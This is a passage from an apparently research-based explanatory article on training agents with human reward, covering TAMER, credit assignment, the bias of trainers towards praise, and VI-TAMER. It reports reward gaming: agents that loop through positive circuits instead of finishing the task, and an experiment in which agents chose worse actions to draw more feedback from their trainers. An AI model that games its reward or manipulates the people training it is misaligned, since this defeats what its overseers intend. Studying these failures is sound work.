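Reward has the opposite effect. If the trainer rewards a mediocre action, the predicted reward for that action rises above 0 and the agent keeps choosing it over actions it has never tried. The trainer then has to punish an action they previously rewarded. This fits the advice in the Tetris instructions to punish more and reward less until the agent makes the wanted move. The agent also depends on what the trainer knows, because a trainer who has never thought of a better move has no reason to punish the current one. Knox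 and Stone note that greedy selection is inadequate when there are actions that the trainer isn't aware of or can't evaluate.

The rule that skips learning when $h$ is 0 protects what the agent has learned. If the program instead treated silence as a label of 0, each silent step would pull the prediction for the chosen action towards 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a single feature equal to 1, a prediction of 0.5 would fall to about 0.18 after 100 silent steps. Once the trainer stopped giving feedback, a well-trained agent would gradually lose its preference for good actions over untried ones. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth of ten games, so this would have damaged many agents in the experiment.

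The drawback is that a TAMER agent of this kind learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, even if the trainer is watching closely and withholding a reward on purpose.

### Dividing credit in fast tasks

When an agent acts several times per second, as in Mountain Car, trainers can't label individual actions. Slowing a simulation may change the character of the task, and slowing a physical task such as flying a helicopter may be impossible. TAMER instead divides each piece of feedback among several recent time steps.

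In 2008 Knox and Stone had suggested giving every earlier action some credit, with the amount shrinking exponentially as the action recedes into the past. This would give the most credit to the latest step, which is the one the trainer has had the least time to react to. The method they published in 2009 uses a *delay density* instead. This is a function, $f_{\text{delay}}(x)$, that describes how likely a trainer is to respond $x$ seconds after the behaviour they are judging. The credit for a time step is the area under this function between the end and the start of the step:

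$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f_{\text{delay}}(x)\,dx$$

Step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the feedback arrived and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, with $t_0 = 0$ for the latest step. The credit $c_i$ is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, so the credits add up to 1. This assumes that each piece of feedback refers to a single state-action pair. Knox and Stone accept that this assumption is sometimes false, but they expect little harm because the credit goes to several neighbouring steps anyway.

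For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is then $1/0.4 = 2.5$ inside that interval and 0 outside it. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a 150-millisecond step ends:

| Time step | Seconds before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
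| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because the trainer couldn't have responded to it in time.

To learn from the press, the program multiplies the features of each step by its credit and adds them up. It then updates the weights as before, using this combined list of features, $\bar{f}$:

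$$\bar{f} = \sum_i c_i f_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \bar{f})\,\bar{f}$$

Suppose the car was rolling right during all four steps. It pushed right in the two oldest steps and left in the two latest, and the trainer presses the positive key once because they liked the push to the right. To keep the example small, use only two features. The first is 1 when the car pushes right while rolling right, and the second is 1 when it pushes left while rolling right. The combined features are

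$$\bar{f} = 0.375\,(1,0) + 0.375\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(0,1) + 0\,(0,1) = (0.75,\ 0.25)$$

Both weights start at zero, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, which is larger than Knox and Stone recommend but makes the numbers easier to read, the weights become 0.075 and 0.025. The next time the car is rolling right, the predicted reward is 0.075 for pushing right, 0.025 for pushing left and 0 for not pushing, so the agent pushes right, as the trainer wanted.

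Pushing left also gained a little undeserved credit, which later feedback can remove. If the car pushes left for four steps and the trainer presses the negative key once, the combined features are $(0, 1)$. The prediction was 0.025 and the feedback is −1, so the error is −1.025 and the weight for pushing left falls to −0.0775.

The real Mountain Car agent used many features, each strongest at one combination of position and speed and weaker farther from it. One press therefore changed the predictions most for situations like those the trainer had just seen.

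Knox later changed how the program combines credit with feedback, and the robot Nexi used the newer version. For each state-action pair, it adds up the credited share of every press that might refer to that pair. In the example above, the single positive press gives the four steps, from latest to earliest, labels of 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. A second positive press 150 milliseconds later would raise them to 0.25, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.375. The program has to wait until no further press could refer to a step before it can finalize that step's label. Each labelled example then consists of one pair and one number, so the program can use almost any supervised-learning method. Nexi's program, for instance, averaged the labels of similar past occasions.

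### Choosing the delay density

In their 2009 position paper, Knox and colleagues proposed the more realistic gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tails off. They fitted it roughly to reaction times that the psychologist William Hockley had measured in people who searched a display and pressed a button to report their decision. They also suggested measuring each trainer's reaction times on a similar search task and adjusting the distribution to match. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes using the same gamma distribution with spoken feedback.

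Poole and Lee report that the gamma distribution, despite its realistic shape, did far worse than a uniform density between 0.28 and 4 seconds in tests of Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER that uses a neural network. The uniform density allows much longer delays than simple reaction times suggest. One possible reason is that people watching an agent need time to judge its behaviour, whereas people in a reaction-time study already know what they are looking for.

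With a wide interval, the agent needs more feedback to tell which actions earned it, because much of the credit goes to steps that the trainer wasn't judging. If steps last 150 milliseconds, an interval from 0.28 to 4 seconds covers about 25 steps and gives each one a credit of only about 0.04.

The choice seems to matter less in some tasks. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which uses feedback to align agents trained on recorded demonstrations, reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76% for windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. These differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations. Poole and Lee say the best choice of density is unclear and largely unexplored.

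### The Tetris experiment

Of the nine people who trained Tetris agents, five knew a lot about artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. Each had two practice runs before the run that counted. The experimenter also offered the AI students and postdocs a choice of Russian vodka or a free meal for training the best player.

Knox and Stone compared the agents' average at the third game, 65.89 lines, with published results for algorithms that learned from the game's score:

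| Method | Average lines at game 3 | Highest average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The two methods with the highest scores, the cross-entropy method and the genetic algorithm, are forms of *policy search*. They try many sets of weights, keep the ones that produce the best games, and make new sets from those, without learning to predict rewards or values. Despite their high final scores, neither learned anything in its first 100 games. The closest competitor to TAMER at game three was a version of relational reinforcement learning that cleared about 42 lines. Its designers rejected it because it had lost its ability to play by the fifth game.

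TAMER learned much faster, but it stopped improving at a level far below the best methods. This was partly because the trainers stopped teaching. Feedback per game rose until the third game and then dropped sharply, even though the games were about as long as before. Knox and Stone also suspected the learning method, because other algorithms that adjust their weights a little after each step had done badly at Tetris. They also raised the possibility that a linear model of these features can represent a very good policy but can't predict human reward accurately.

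The choice of features doesn't explain the gap, because the cross-entropy method in the table used a linear combination of the same features, according to Knox and Stone. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019), a survey of Tetris algorithms, lists three other methods that used essentially these features and cleared between about 2,800 and 6,800 lines. It also describes a program by Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player, who chose six features and set their weights by trial and error. His program cleared about 660,000 lines per game. Someone who can program may therefore be able to pass on far more of what they know about Tetris by writing code than by pressing two keys, although it takes longer. Later learning algorithms reached 51 million lines.

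These comparisons are rough. Algorta and Şimşek warn that small differences in how researchers implement Tetris cause very large differences in scores, and that scores vary widely from one game to the next. TAMER's average of 65.89 lines in game three comes from just nine games, one per trainer. In game nine, when most of the agents were no longer learning, a single game of 809 lines added about 90 lines to the average. The game-three average is therefore uncertain, but the gap between TAMER and methods that had learned nothing by game three is too large for these variations in scores to explain.

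Knox and Stone also found that their agent didn't get worse after reaching its peak, while the scores of the other algorithms that learned to predict rewards or values later fell by more than half. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from training by one of the researchers. Most participants stopped giving feedback too early to test it.

### The Mountain Car experiment

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which had to drive a car to the top of the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. Each person trained three agents, usually for 20 episodes per agent. An episode ended when the car reached the goal. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice and reported the results of the other two.

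The instructions were more demanding than those for Tetris. The AI students and postdocs first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, because Knox and Stone worried that trainers might accept an agent that was merely good enough. Since these trainers could already do the task, their results don't show that people can teach something they can't do. The instructions also told trainers to respond immediately and consistently, and not to give feedback on an action they expected but hadn't yet seen, because TAMER would credit that feedback to whatever the car had just been doing.

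Knox and Stone compared the TAMER agents with two Sarsa(λ) agents that used the same features and the same kind of linear model, but learned from a coded reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent to earn the highest total reward over the first 3 episodes, and the other over the first 20. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this for 50 or more rounds.

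On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the 3-episode Sarsa(λ) agent throughout. They were also faster than the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes and about equal to it afterward. Over all 20 episodes, the TAMER agents took less total time than either Sarsa(λ) agent.

The result depended on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa(λ) agents, but those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. Knox and Stone chose these groups by performance after the experiment, so some gap between them was inevitable. It is still encouraging that the worst trainers' agents came fairly close to an algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned for this exact task.

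The comparison favours Sarsa(λ) in one way, because its tuning drew on many earlier attempts that don't count towards its 20 episodes. But it also leaves out human effort. The trainers had practised, and had to watch and respond throughout, while Sarsa(λ) ran unattended. TAMER reduces the number of episodes the agent needs, which matters most when practice wears out a robot or mistakes can do serious damage, as with a car on a real road. In a fast simulation, where another thousand episodes take little time, a tuned algorithm with a coded reward may be the better choice. Knox and Stone concluded that such algorithms are better at reaching the highest final performance.

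### Trainers with and without technical training

Technical background made little visible difference in either task. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. For Tetris, Knox and Stone reported the two groups separately only to show that people without technical training could use the method, and said that comparing the groups would need much more data and better controls.

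With four people in the smaller group each time, even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The number of trainers who couldn't program is also uncertain. Knox and Stone put it at a quarter or more in each task, but the four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background were only 21% of the nineteen. Some of the others may have studied the subject without learning to program. The experiments show that a few people without technical training can teach an agent these two tasks, which was new at the time, but they give little evidence of how well such people do in general.

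### When trainers can't judge in time

Both experiments suited TAMER because the trainers could see everything that mattered and knew almost at once whether a move was good. If a trainer needs longer to judge a move, the credit assigner applies the feedback to the wrong actions rather than just losing it.

If a Mountain Car trainer needs two seconds to decide that a push was a mistake, the car has acted about 13 more times by then, at 150 milliseconds per step. The assumed delay is at most 0.6 seconds, so the punishment goes entirely to more recent pushes. If the car has changed direction in the meantime, those may be the pushes the trainer wants. The same problem occurs in Tetris when a trainer realises three pieces later that a placement was bad, because the program applies the punishment to the most recent completed placement.

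A wider delay density helps only if the delay stays within a few seconds, and it makes each press less precise. It can't help when the trainer learns the result much later, or when part of the behaviour is out of sight. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such cases by passing a late reward back through the values of earlier states. TAMER can't do this because it sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.

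## How do people actually reward and punish?

Researchers who watched people train agents found that human reward often fits none of three assumptions made in ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, however long the agent has been running, as it does with a coded reward function. The second is that a reward refers to something the agent has already done, and the third is that reward is worth collecting.

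### Cobot and the trainers who stopped

Cobot was a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat, move between rooms and act out emotions by typing verbs. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine actions to choose from every few minutes. It could raise a topic of conversation (in four ways), start a word game called a roll call (in two ways), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but for less. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, so that a few keen trainers couldn't dominate.

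From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 users who gave them, 218 gave 20 or fewer, while one, "User M", gave 594. Cobot learned almost no preference among its actions for most users, but for User M it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time, which matched what User M had rewarded.

Rising average reward is the usual sign that a reinforcement-learning agent is improving, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may have tired of actions they once enjoyed, because novelty is highly valued in LambdaMOO, or they may have seen no need to keep commenting once Cobot behaved as they wished. To support the second explanation, Isbell and colleagues note that User M and another dedicated trainer gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had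 learned what they liked. Boredom could have caused the same decline, so these two cases don't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, people are not a fixed and tireless source of reward, and the amount of reward they give is a poor measure of how well the agent is doing.

### Rewarding what comes next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, the simulated robot in the virtual kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states. Trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object to make the message about that object. Sophie's algorithm didn't use the choice of object, but the researchers recorded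 it to find out what people were trying to communicate. Seventeen of the 18 taught the task successfully.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, so a message about an object should have referred to the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these messages did. Fifteen also rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Because an empty bowl or tray on the shelf isn't an achievement to reward, Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people were telling Sophie to use it next. Many trainers confirmed this in interviews, though others said they hadn't understood what the object messages meant. Being able to click on objects may also have encouraged people to point things out, so trainers with only two keys might guide an agent less often.

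Using reward to suggest a future action violates the assumption that reward refers to the past. If a trainer rewards the bowl to suggest that Sophie pick it up, the algorithm credits her previous action, which may have been a mistake.

In a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let the robot take guidance as well as feedback. Its learning improved significantly on several measures in a new user study. To give trainers more information, the project also tried a version in which the robot's gaze showed its intended next action (MIT Media Lab, *Sophie's Kitchen*).

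When people have several ways to teach, they seem to use feedback mainly as a supplement. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment by Koachar and others in which people could give feedback, give demonstrations, teach concepts by example and test the agent's skills. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and those who used feedback almost always did so after another kind of teaching.

People also respond to actions they think an agent is about to take. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) compares this to shouting at a child walking towards a dangerous street, or at a dog inching towards a steak. Neither has done anything wrong yet. TAMER would apply such a warning to the steps the agent had just taken.

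Knox and colleagues built a prototype that accepts these warnings. While the robot Nexi carries out one action, it says the name of the next, such as "left". The trainer has two buttons for judging the current action and two more for judging the announced one. The program assigns credit separately for the two kinds of feedback, then learns a single reward model from the combined examples. The extra buttons could prevent harm and also save time, because Nexi took a while to recover its position after a bad move. Knox and colleagues had not yet tested these benefits by comparing training with and without the extra buttons. Apart from the kitchen study, their evidence that trainers judge intended actions came from informal testing.

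### More praise than punishment

In the kitchen study, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. This bias was already there in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was performing worst and 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected that Sophie earned more praise because she improved during training, but that would not explain why the bias appeared so early.

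Knox and Stone later found the same bias among people who had trained TAMER agents. They added up the positive and negative reward from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers. Of these 46, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear 10 lines per game gave more reward than punishment, and many of those agents averaged less than one line.

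Thomaz and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, or feel bad about punishing it. Some trainers said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped punishing Sophie because it seemed to ignore them, since such agents often show no immediate reaction. The researchers therefore planned to have Sophie undo an action after negative feedback, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up.

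The last explanation is probably incomplete, because TAMER agents can change their behaviour soon after a punishment and their trainers were at least as positive. The encouragement explanation has some support. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative feedback evened out when people could also give a reward directly to the robot. Some of the earlier praise may therefore have been meant for Sophie in general rather than for its latest action.

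The bias also depends on the agent. In another experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 online workers teach a simulated robot to find its way through a grid. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors. Two-thirds of the workers gave mostly positive reward, including all ten who trained a myopic agent. But most workers whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 mostly punished them. These agents performed much worse, so their trainers had more to punish. One worker, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked, which is the opposite of what some of Sophie's trainers experienced.

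Ordinary reinforcement learning works with both positive and negative rewards, so a programmer can choose the balance to suit the task. For example, a penalty for every time step gives an agent a reason to finish quickly. Human trainers set the balance without thinking about its effect on the algorithm. If they praise more than they punish, they can give an agent that considers future rewards an incentive to avoid finishing the task.

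### How trainers respond to the learner

Trainers gave more feedback as the session went on, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less. Trainers sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. By the third quarter, many were sending about one reward per action. In interviews, trainers said they had given more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie didn't react at once. Many had also noticed that messages about objects had no special effect and stopped using them, although nobody had told them how the algorithm worked.

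Feedback to Cobot declined, but the two studies covered different stages of training. Sophie's trainers stopped when they thought they had taught enough, usually within a single session, while Cobot's users could go on for months after it had learned their preferences. The trainers in the 2009 Tetris experiment showed both patterns, first giving more feedback and then much less.

In both cases, the reward for an action depends partly on how the trainer thinks the learning is going. This breaks the assumption that reward depends only on the state and the action. The timing of the rewards can also be unhelpful, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent benefits more from rewards early in training than later.

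In 2012, Knox and colleagues directly tested two possible influences on trainers. Undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin gave feedback to TAMER agents playing Tetris. At regular intervals, the researchers copied what each agent had learned and tested the copy on 20 games without further feedback.

The first experiment tested whether knowing that they are teaching affects how people train an agent. The researchers told 27 participants that the agent would learn from their feedback. They told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the agent was learning from them too. Some of the researchers expected people who knew they were teaching to ease off once the agent was doing reasonably well, in which case it might be useful to deceive trainers. Others expected these people to be more engaged and to train better agents.

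Neither prediction came true. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A study can miss a real difference because it is too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The performance data were 4.28 times as likely if the role had no effect as if it had one, and the data on feedback frequency were 4.67 times as likely. These ratios depend on which differences the researchers considered plausible beforehand, but they are moderate evidence that the two roles had similar effects.

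The result also complicates the explanation that people give more feedback when they see it working, since the critics had no reason to think their feedback did anything. But the instructions may have hidden a difference between the groups. Knox and colleagues had told participants to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move, and both groups gave feedback very often. For the second experiment, the researchers changed the wording to ask for feedback only if participants felt it was necessary.

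That experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. There were three groups:

| Group | Trainers | How the agent chose its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | Always took the action with the highest predicted reward |
| Reactive | 30 | Tended to choose worse actions when its own trainer's feedback slowed |
| Yoked | 30 | Tended to choose worse actions when the feedback of a matched trainer in the reactive group had slowed |

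The yoked group separates the effect of bad behaviour in general from the effect of bad behaviour that follows a lapse in the trainer's own feedback. Knox and colleagues predicted that reactive agents would get the most feedback and therefore learn best.

Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and the greedy agents learned significantly better than the other two. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play fairly well, because misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly. Among these trainers, those with reactive agents gave feedback most often, but the difference from the greedy group was only marginally significant.

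Knox and colleagues conclude from this that misbehaviour can increase feedback, but the evidence is weak. The smaller analysis kept 16 of the 19 trainers in the greedy group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because excluding one trainer also meant excluding the person matched with them. The remaining trainers may therefore have differed between groups in ways unrelated to the agent's misbehaviour.

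The evidence for the drop in learning is stronger. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves helped the agents tell mediocre actions from bad ones, when they needed to distinguish between the best few. Frustration may also have made the trainers' feedback worse.

Even so, the experiment raises the possibility that an agent could take a bad action to influence the person rewarding it, rather than to explore. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not account for this.

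### Incentives or messages

When parents give a child a sticker for using the toilet, they may be offering an incentive to do it again. They may also be telling the child that this was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to find out whether people, when they teach, have in mind a learner who seeks rewards or one who treats them as feedback.

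Participants trained a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path from one corner to a house in another and stay out of the garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a continuous scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded each response from −1 to 1.

The experiment tested whether this feedback created a *positive circuit*, a repeatable loop of behaviour that earns more reward than punishment. From the starting corner, the dog could take three steps along the path, cut back through the garden and return to the start. If each of the four acceptable steps earned 0.5 and each of the two bad steps lost 0.5, every lap would earn 1. A dog that acted only to collect reward would keep repeating the lap and never enter the house, while one that treated feedback as information about which steps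 were right would go to the house however much a lap earned.

In the first experiment, 39 online workers judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog. The feedback from 36 of the workers added up to a net reward for the lap, and the average across all 39 was 1.20. Only one worker gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

Of the others, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 judged whether the dog was in a permitted place, and rewarded it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. A dog taught this second way could keep earning rewards just by pacing back and forth. Most of these 17 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the goal.

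Judging isolated steps gives people little reason to think about loops, so in the second experiment 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's movements were the same for everyone. It appeared to improve, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and then walked the lap on day eight. Twenty-four people gave it a net reward for the lap, and the average was 0.67. Participants also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as training went on, as if weaning the dog off them. Smaller rewards would weaken the incentive to go in circles, but for most people the incentive remained. But the dog walked the lap only once, so trainers had little chance to notice and correct the problem.

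In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues followed this up with a larger series of experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In the last set, people taught algorithms that learned from their feedback. Some algorithms maximised reward, and others treated the feedback as a message. If people had been thinking in terms of incentives, they should have changed their feedback when a learner began to exploit it. Ho and colleagues found a strong bias towards using feedback as communication across all the experiments.

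They also describe how a learner could interpret feedback as a message. The learner considers each policy $\pi^*$ that the trainer might want, and asks how likely the feedback so far would be if that were the one:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(h_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is how plausible the policy seemed before training, and $h_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Suppose a dog at a fork thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to go left or right, and expects praise for 90% of correct turns and 10% of wrong ones. If it goes left and is praised, the probability that left is correct rises from 50% to 90%. Praise for a second left turn raises it to about 99%. After that, more praise adds almost no information, so the dog has no reason to go back for more.

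The experiments are good evidence that people don't design their feedback for a learner that maximises total reward over time. They are weaker evidence that people use feedback to communicate, because a trainer who thought dogs cared only about the present might give the same feedback. Ho and colleagues checked for this in the 2015 study by asking participants about the dogs' preferences. In the first experiment, 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Most people therefore seem to have thought the lap would be worthwhile for the dog, though they may not have had this in mind while training it. The simple version of the communication model, in which praise means an action was correct, also doesn't explain why so many people praised any step on the path.

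Later work suggests that people also see punishment between humans as a message. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports experiments in which people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) note that some trainers also use a lack of feedback as a signal.

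## Should the agent look ahead to future human reward?

A TAMER agent uses a discount factor of 0, so only the trainer considers the future consequences of the agent's actions. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone investigated whether an agent could take over some of that work by maximising the sum of future human reward, but many of their agents avoided the goal as a result.

### What reward can convey at each discount factor

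At $\gamma = 0$, human reward can convey only a policy. The trainer has to give the right action in each state more reward than the others, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging the agent. But the agent doesn't need to plan, and its designer can use the well-developed tools of supervised learning.

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, reward can also convey the goal. Suppose every step earns −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 0. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will look for the shortest route, even though the trainer hasn't indicated which way to go. Such an agent might need less training and find a better route than the trainer knows, and it could look for another if the usual route were blocked.

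A high discount factor makes it possible for a trainer to convey more than a preferred route, but doesn't guarantee it. A trainer who gives +1 for each step along the route and −1 for any other step still conveys only the route. Some participants in Knox and Stone's experiments described training in roughly this way.

Knox and Stone were the first to point out that earlier systems had all discounted human reward more heavily than is usual for coded reward. Cobot used a discount factor of 0.7 and the virtual kitchen used 0.75, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for about 3% and 6% as much as an immediate one, respectively. Two other systems used 0.9. A system for training the controller of a prosthetic limb used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13%. Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers for these values. They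 suspected that the researchers had discounted so heavily because people give more reward than punishment, which causes trouble for an agent that looks far ahead.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

The trouble arises in *episodic* tasks, which end when the agent reaches certain states, such as a goal, and then restart. The agent doesn't treat reward in the next episode as a consequence of its actions in this one, so it treats reaching the goal as the end of reward.

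Suppose the agent can repeat a positive circuit, such as the dog's lap through the garden. If each lap earns a total of $L$ and the path to the goal earns a total of $G$, then at $\gamma = 1$ the agent collects more than $G$ after more than $G/L$ laps. Since it can keep going, looping forever is worth more than reaching the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles had the same problem with a coded reward.

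Discounting makes the value of the loop finite. If each step of the loop earns $r$, the loop is worth

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

If the path to the goal has $n$ steps that each earn $p$, followed by a final step that earns $g$, it is worth

$$p\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n g$$

For example, compare a loop that averages 0.5 per step with a path of five steps that earn 1 each, followed by a goal reward of 10:

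| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Value of going to the goal | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 50 | 14.4 | Loop |
| 1 | Unlimited | 15 | Loop |

The preference reverses at a discount factor of about 0.96. At 0.99, the trainer would have to give the goal a reward of more than 47 to make it more attractive. If each key press gives a reward of 1, that means 48 presses for a single step.

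A trainer who is generous overall makes the problem worse. If the trainer in this example gave 1 extra point for every step, good or bad, the loop would gain 100 in value at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the path to the goal would gain less than 6 because it lasts only six steps. The extra points don't help the agent tell which steps are better, but they give it a strong reason not to finish.

Trainers could prevent this by making sure no loop earns a positive total reward. Knox and Stone doubted people would find this natural, and predicted that agents using low discount factors would do better at episodic tasks.

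### VI-TAMER, an agent that plans ahead

To test this prediction, Knox and Stone needed an agent that was good at maximising future reward. Otherwise, a failure might have come from poor learning instead of from the objective. Their VI-TAMER algorithm combines TAMER's model of human reward, $\hat{H}$, with a standard planning method called *value iteration*. The planner repeatedly goes through every state and updates its estimated value:

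$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

To update a state's value, the agent considers each action and adds the predicted human reward to the discounted value of the state that the action leads to. The highest of these sums becomes the state's new value. If the trainer heavily rewards a step into the goal, the first sweep through the states raises the value of the cell just before the goal. Later sweeps pass this value back along the route, multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step.

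Four processes run in parallel. One chooses actions using the same sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and another performs the sweeps. The other two assign credit and update the reward model, as in TAMER. In Knox and Stone's grid world, the planner made about 40 sweeps between actions, so it adapted to new feedback within a few steps.

With $\gamma = 0$, VI-TAMER acts like an ordinary TAMER agent. Knox and Stone could therefore change how far the agent looked ahead without changing anything else. In these experiments, the program updated the reward model even on steps without feedback, so silence counted as a reward of 0.

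Unlike TAMER, VI-TAMER needs the transition function $T$, which gives the result of each action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes this requirement as a limitation, along with the special treatment the approach needs for the end of a task.

### Tasks that end at the goal

Before testing VI-TAMER with live trainers, Knox and Stone ran the Mountain Car test from the first section, in which the stored feedback of all 19 trainers led to failure at $\gamma = 1$. They tried 15 discount factors with each trainer's reward model, each time letting a version of Sarsa(λ) learn for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

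Performance fell as the discount factor rose. At 0.99, agents trained with 18 of the 19 models never reached the goal in the final 500 episodes. Knox and Stone watched agents trained at $\gamma = 1$ with five of the models, and each agent kept repeating a loop. These agents had often performed well early on, then suddenly got worse once they discovered how to collect more reward. They therefore probably did not fail because the task was too hard to learn.

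Because these trainers had taught myopic agents, Knox and Stone also needed people to train far-sighted ones directly. They did this in the previous section's grid experiment, where 42 online workers trained VI-TAMER agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The trainers had to teach the agent, a simulated robot frog, to find water as fast as possible. It moved up, down, left or right through a 30-cell maze, taking a step every 0.8 seconds. The shortest route took 19 steps.

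The workers first steered the frog to the water three times themselves, then had a practice training session. One key gave +1, another gave −1, and faster pressing sent a stronger signal. Trainers whose robots performed in the better half earned 25% extra. The session that counted ended after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps, so it lasted at most four minutes.

Again, success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than those with 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but one group had only ten trainers and the other only eight.

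A high ratio of reward to punishment was closely linked to failure. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had a trainer with a higher ratio than any trainer whose agent did reach it. The ratio that separated the two groups fell as the discount factor rose, so trainers of more far-sighted agents had to punish more relative to reward to succeed. The link is hard to explain as trainers reacting to their agents' performance, because people would normally punish a failing agent more.

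Knox and Stone then searched the 42 reward models for loops with a positive total reward. Thirty-five of the models had at least one, including all ten from the $\gamma = 0$ group. Those loops did no harm during training, because a myopic agent doesn't add up the reward around a loop, but they would have trapped an agent with $\gamma = 1$.

About half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit, since a few highly rewarded steps close together can form a loop even when the overall balance is negative. The seven reward models without a positive circuit all came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 points of reward for every point of punishment.

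### Letting the task continue

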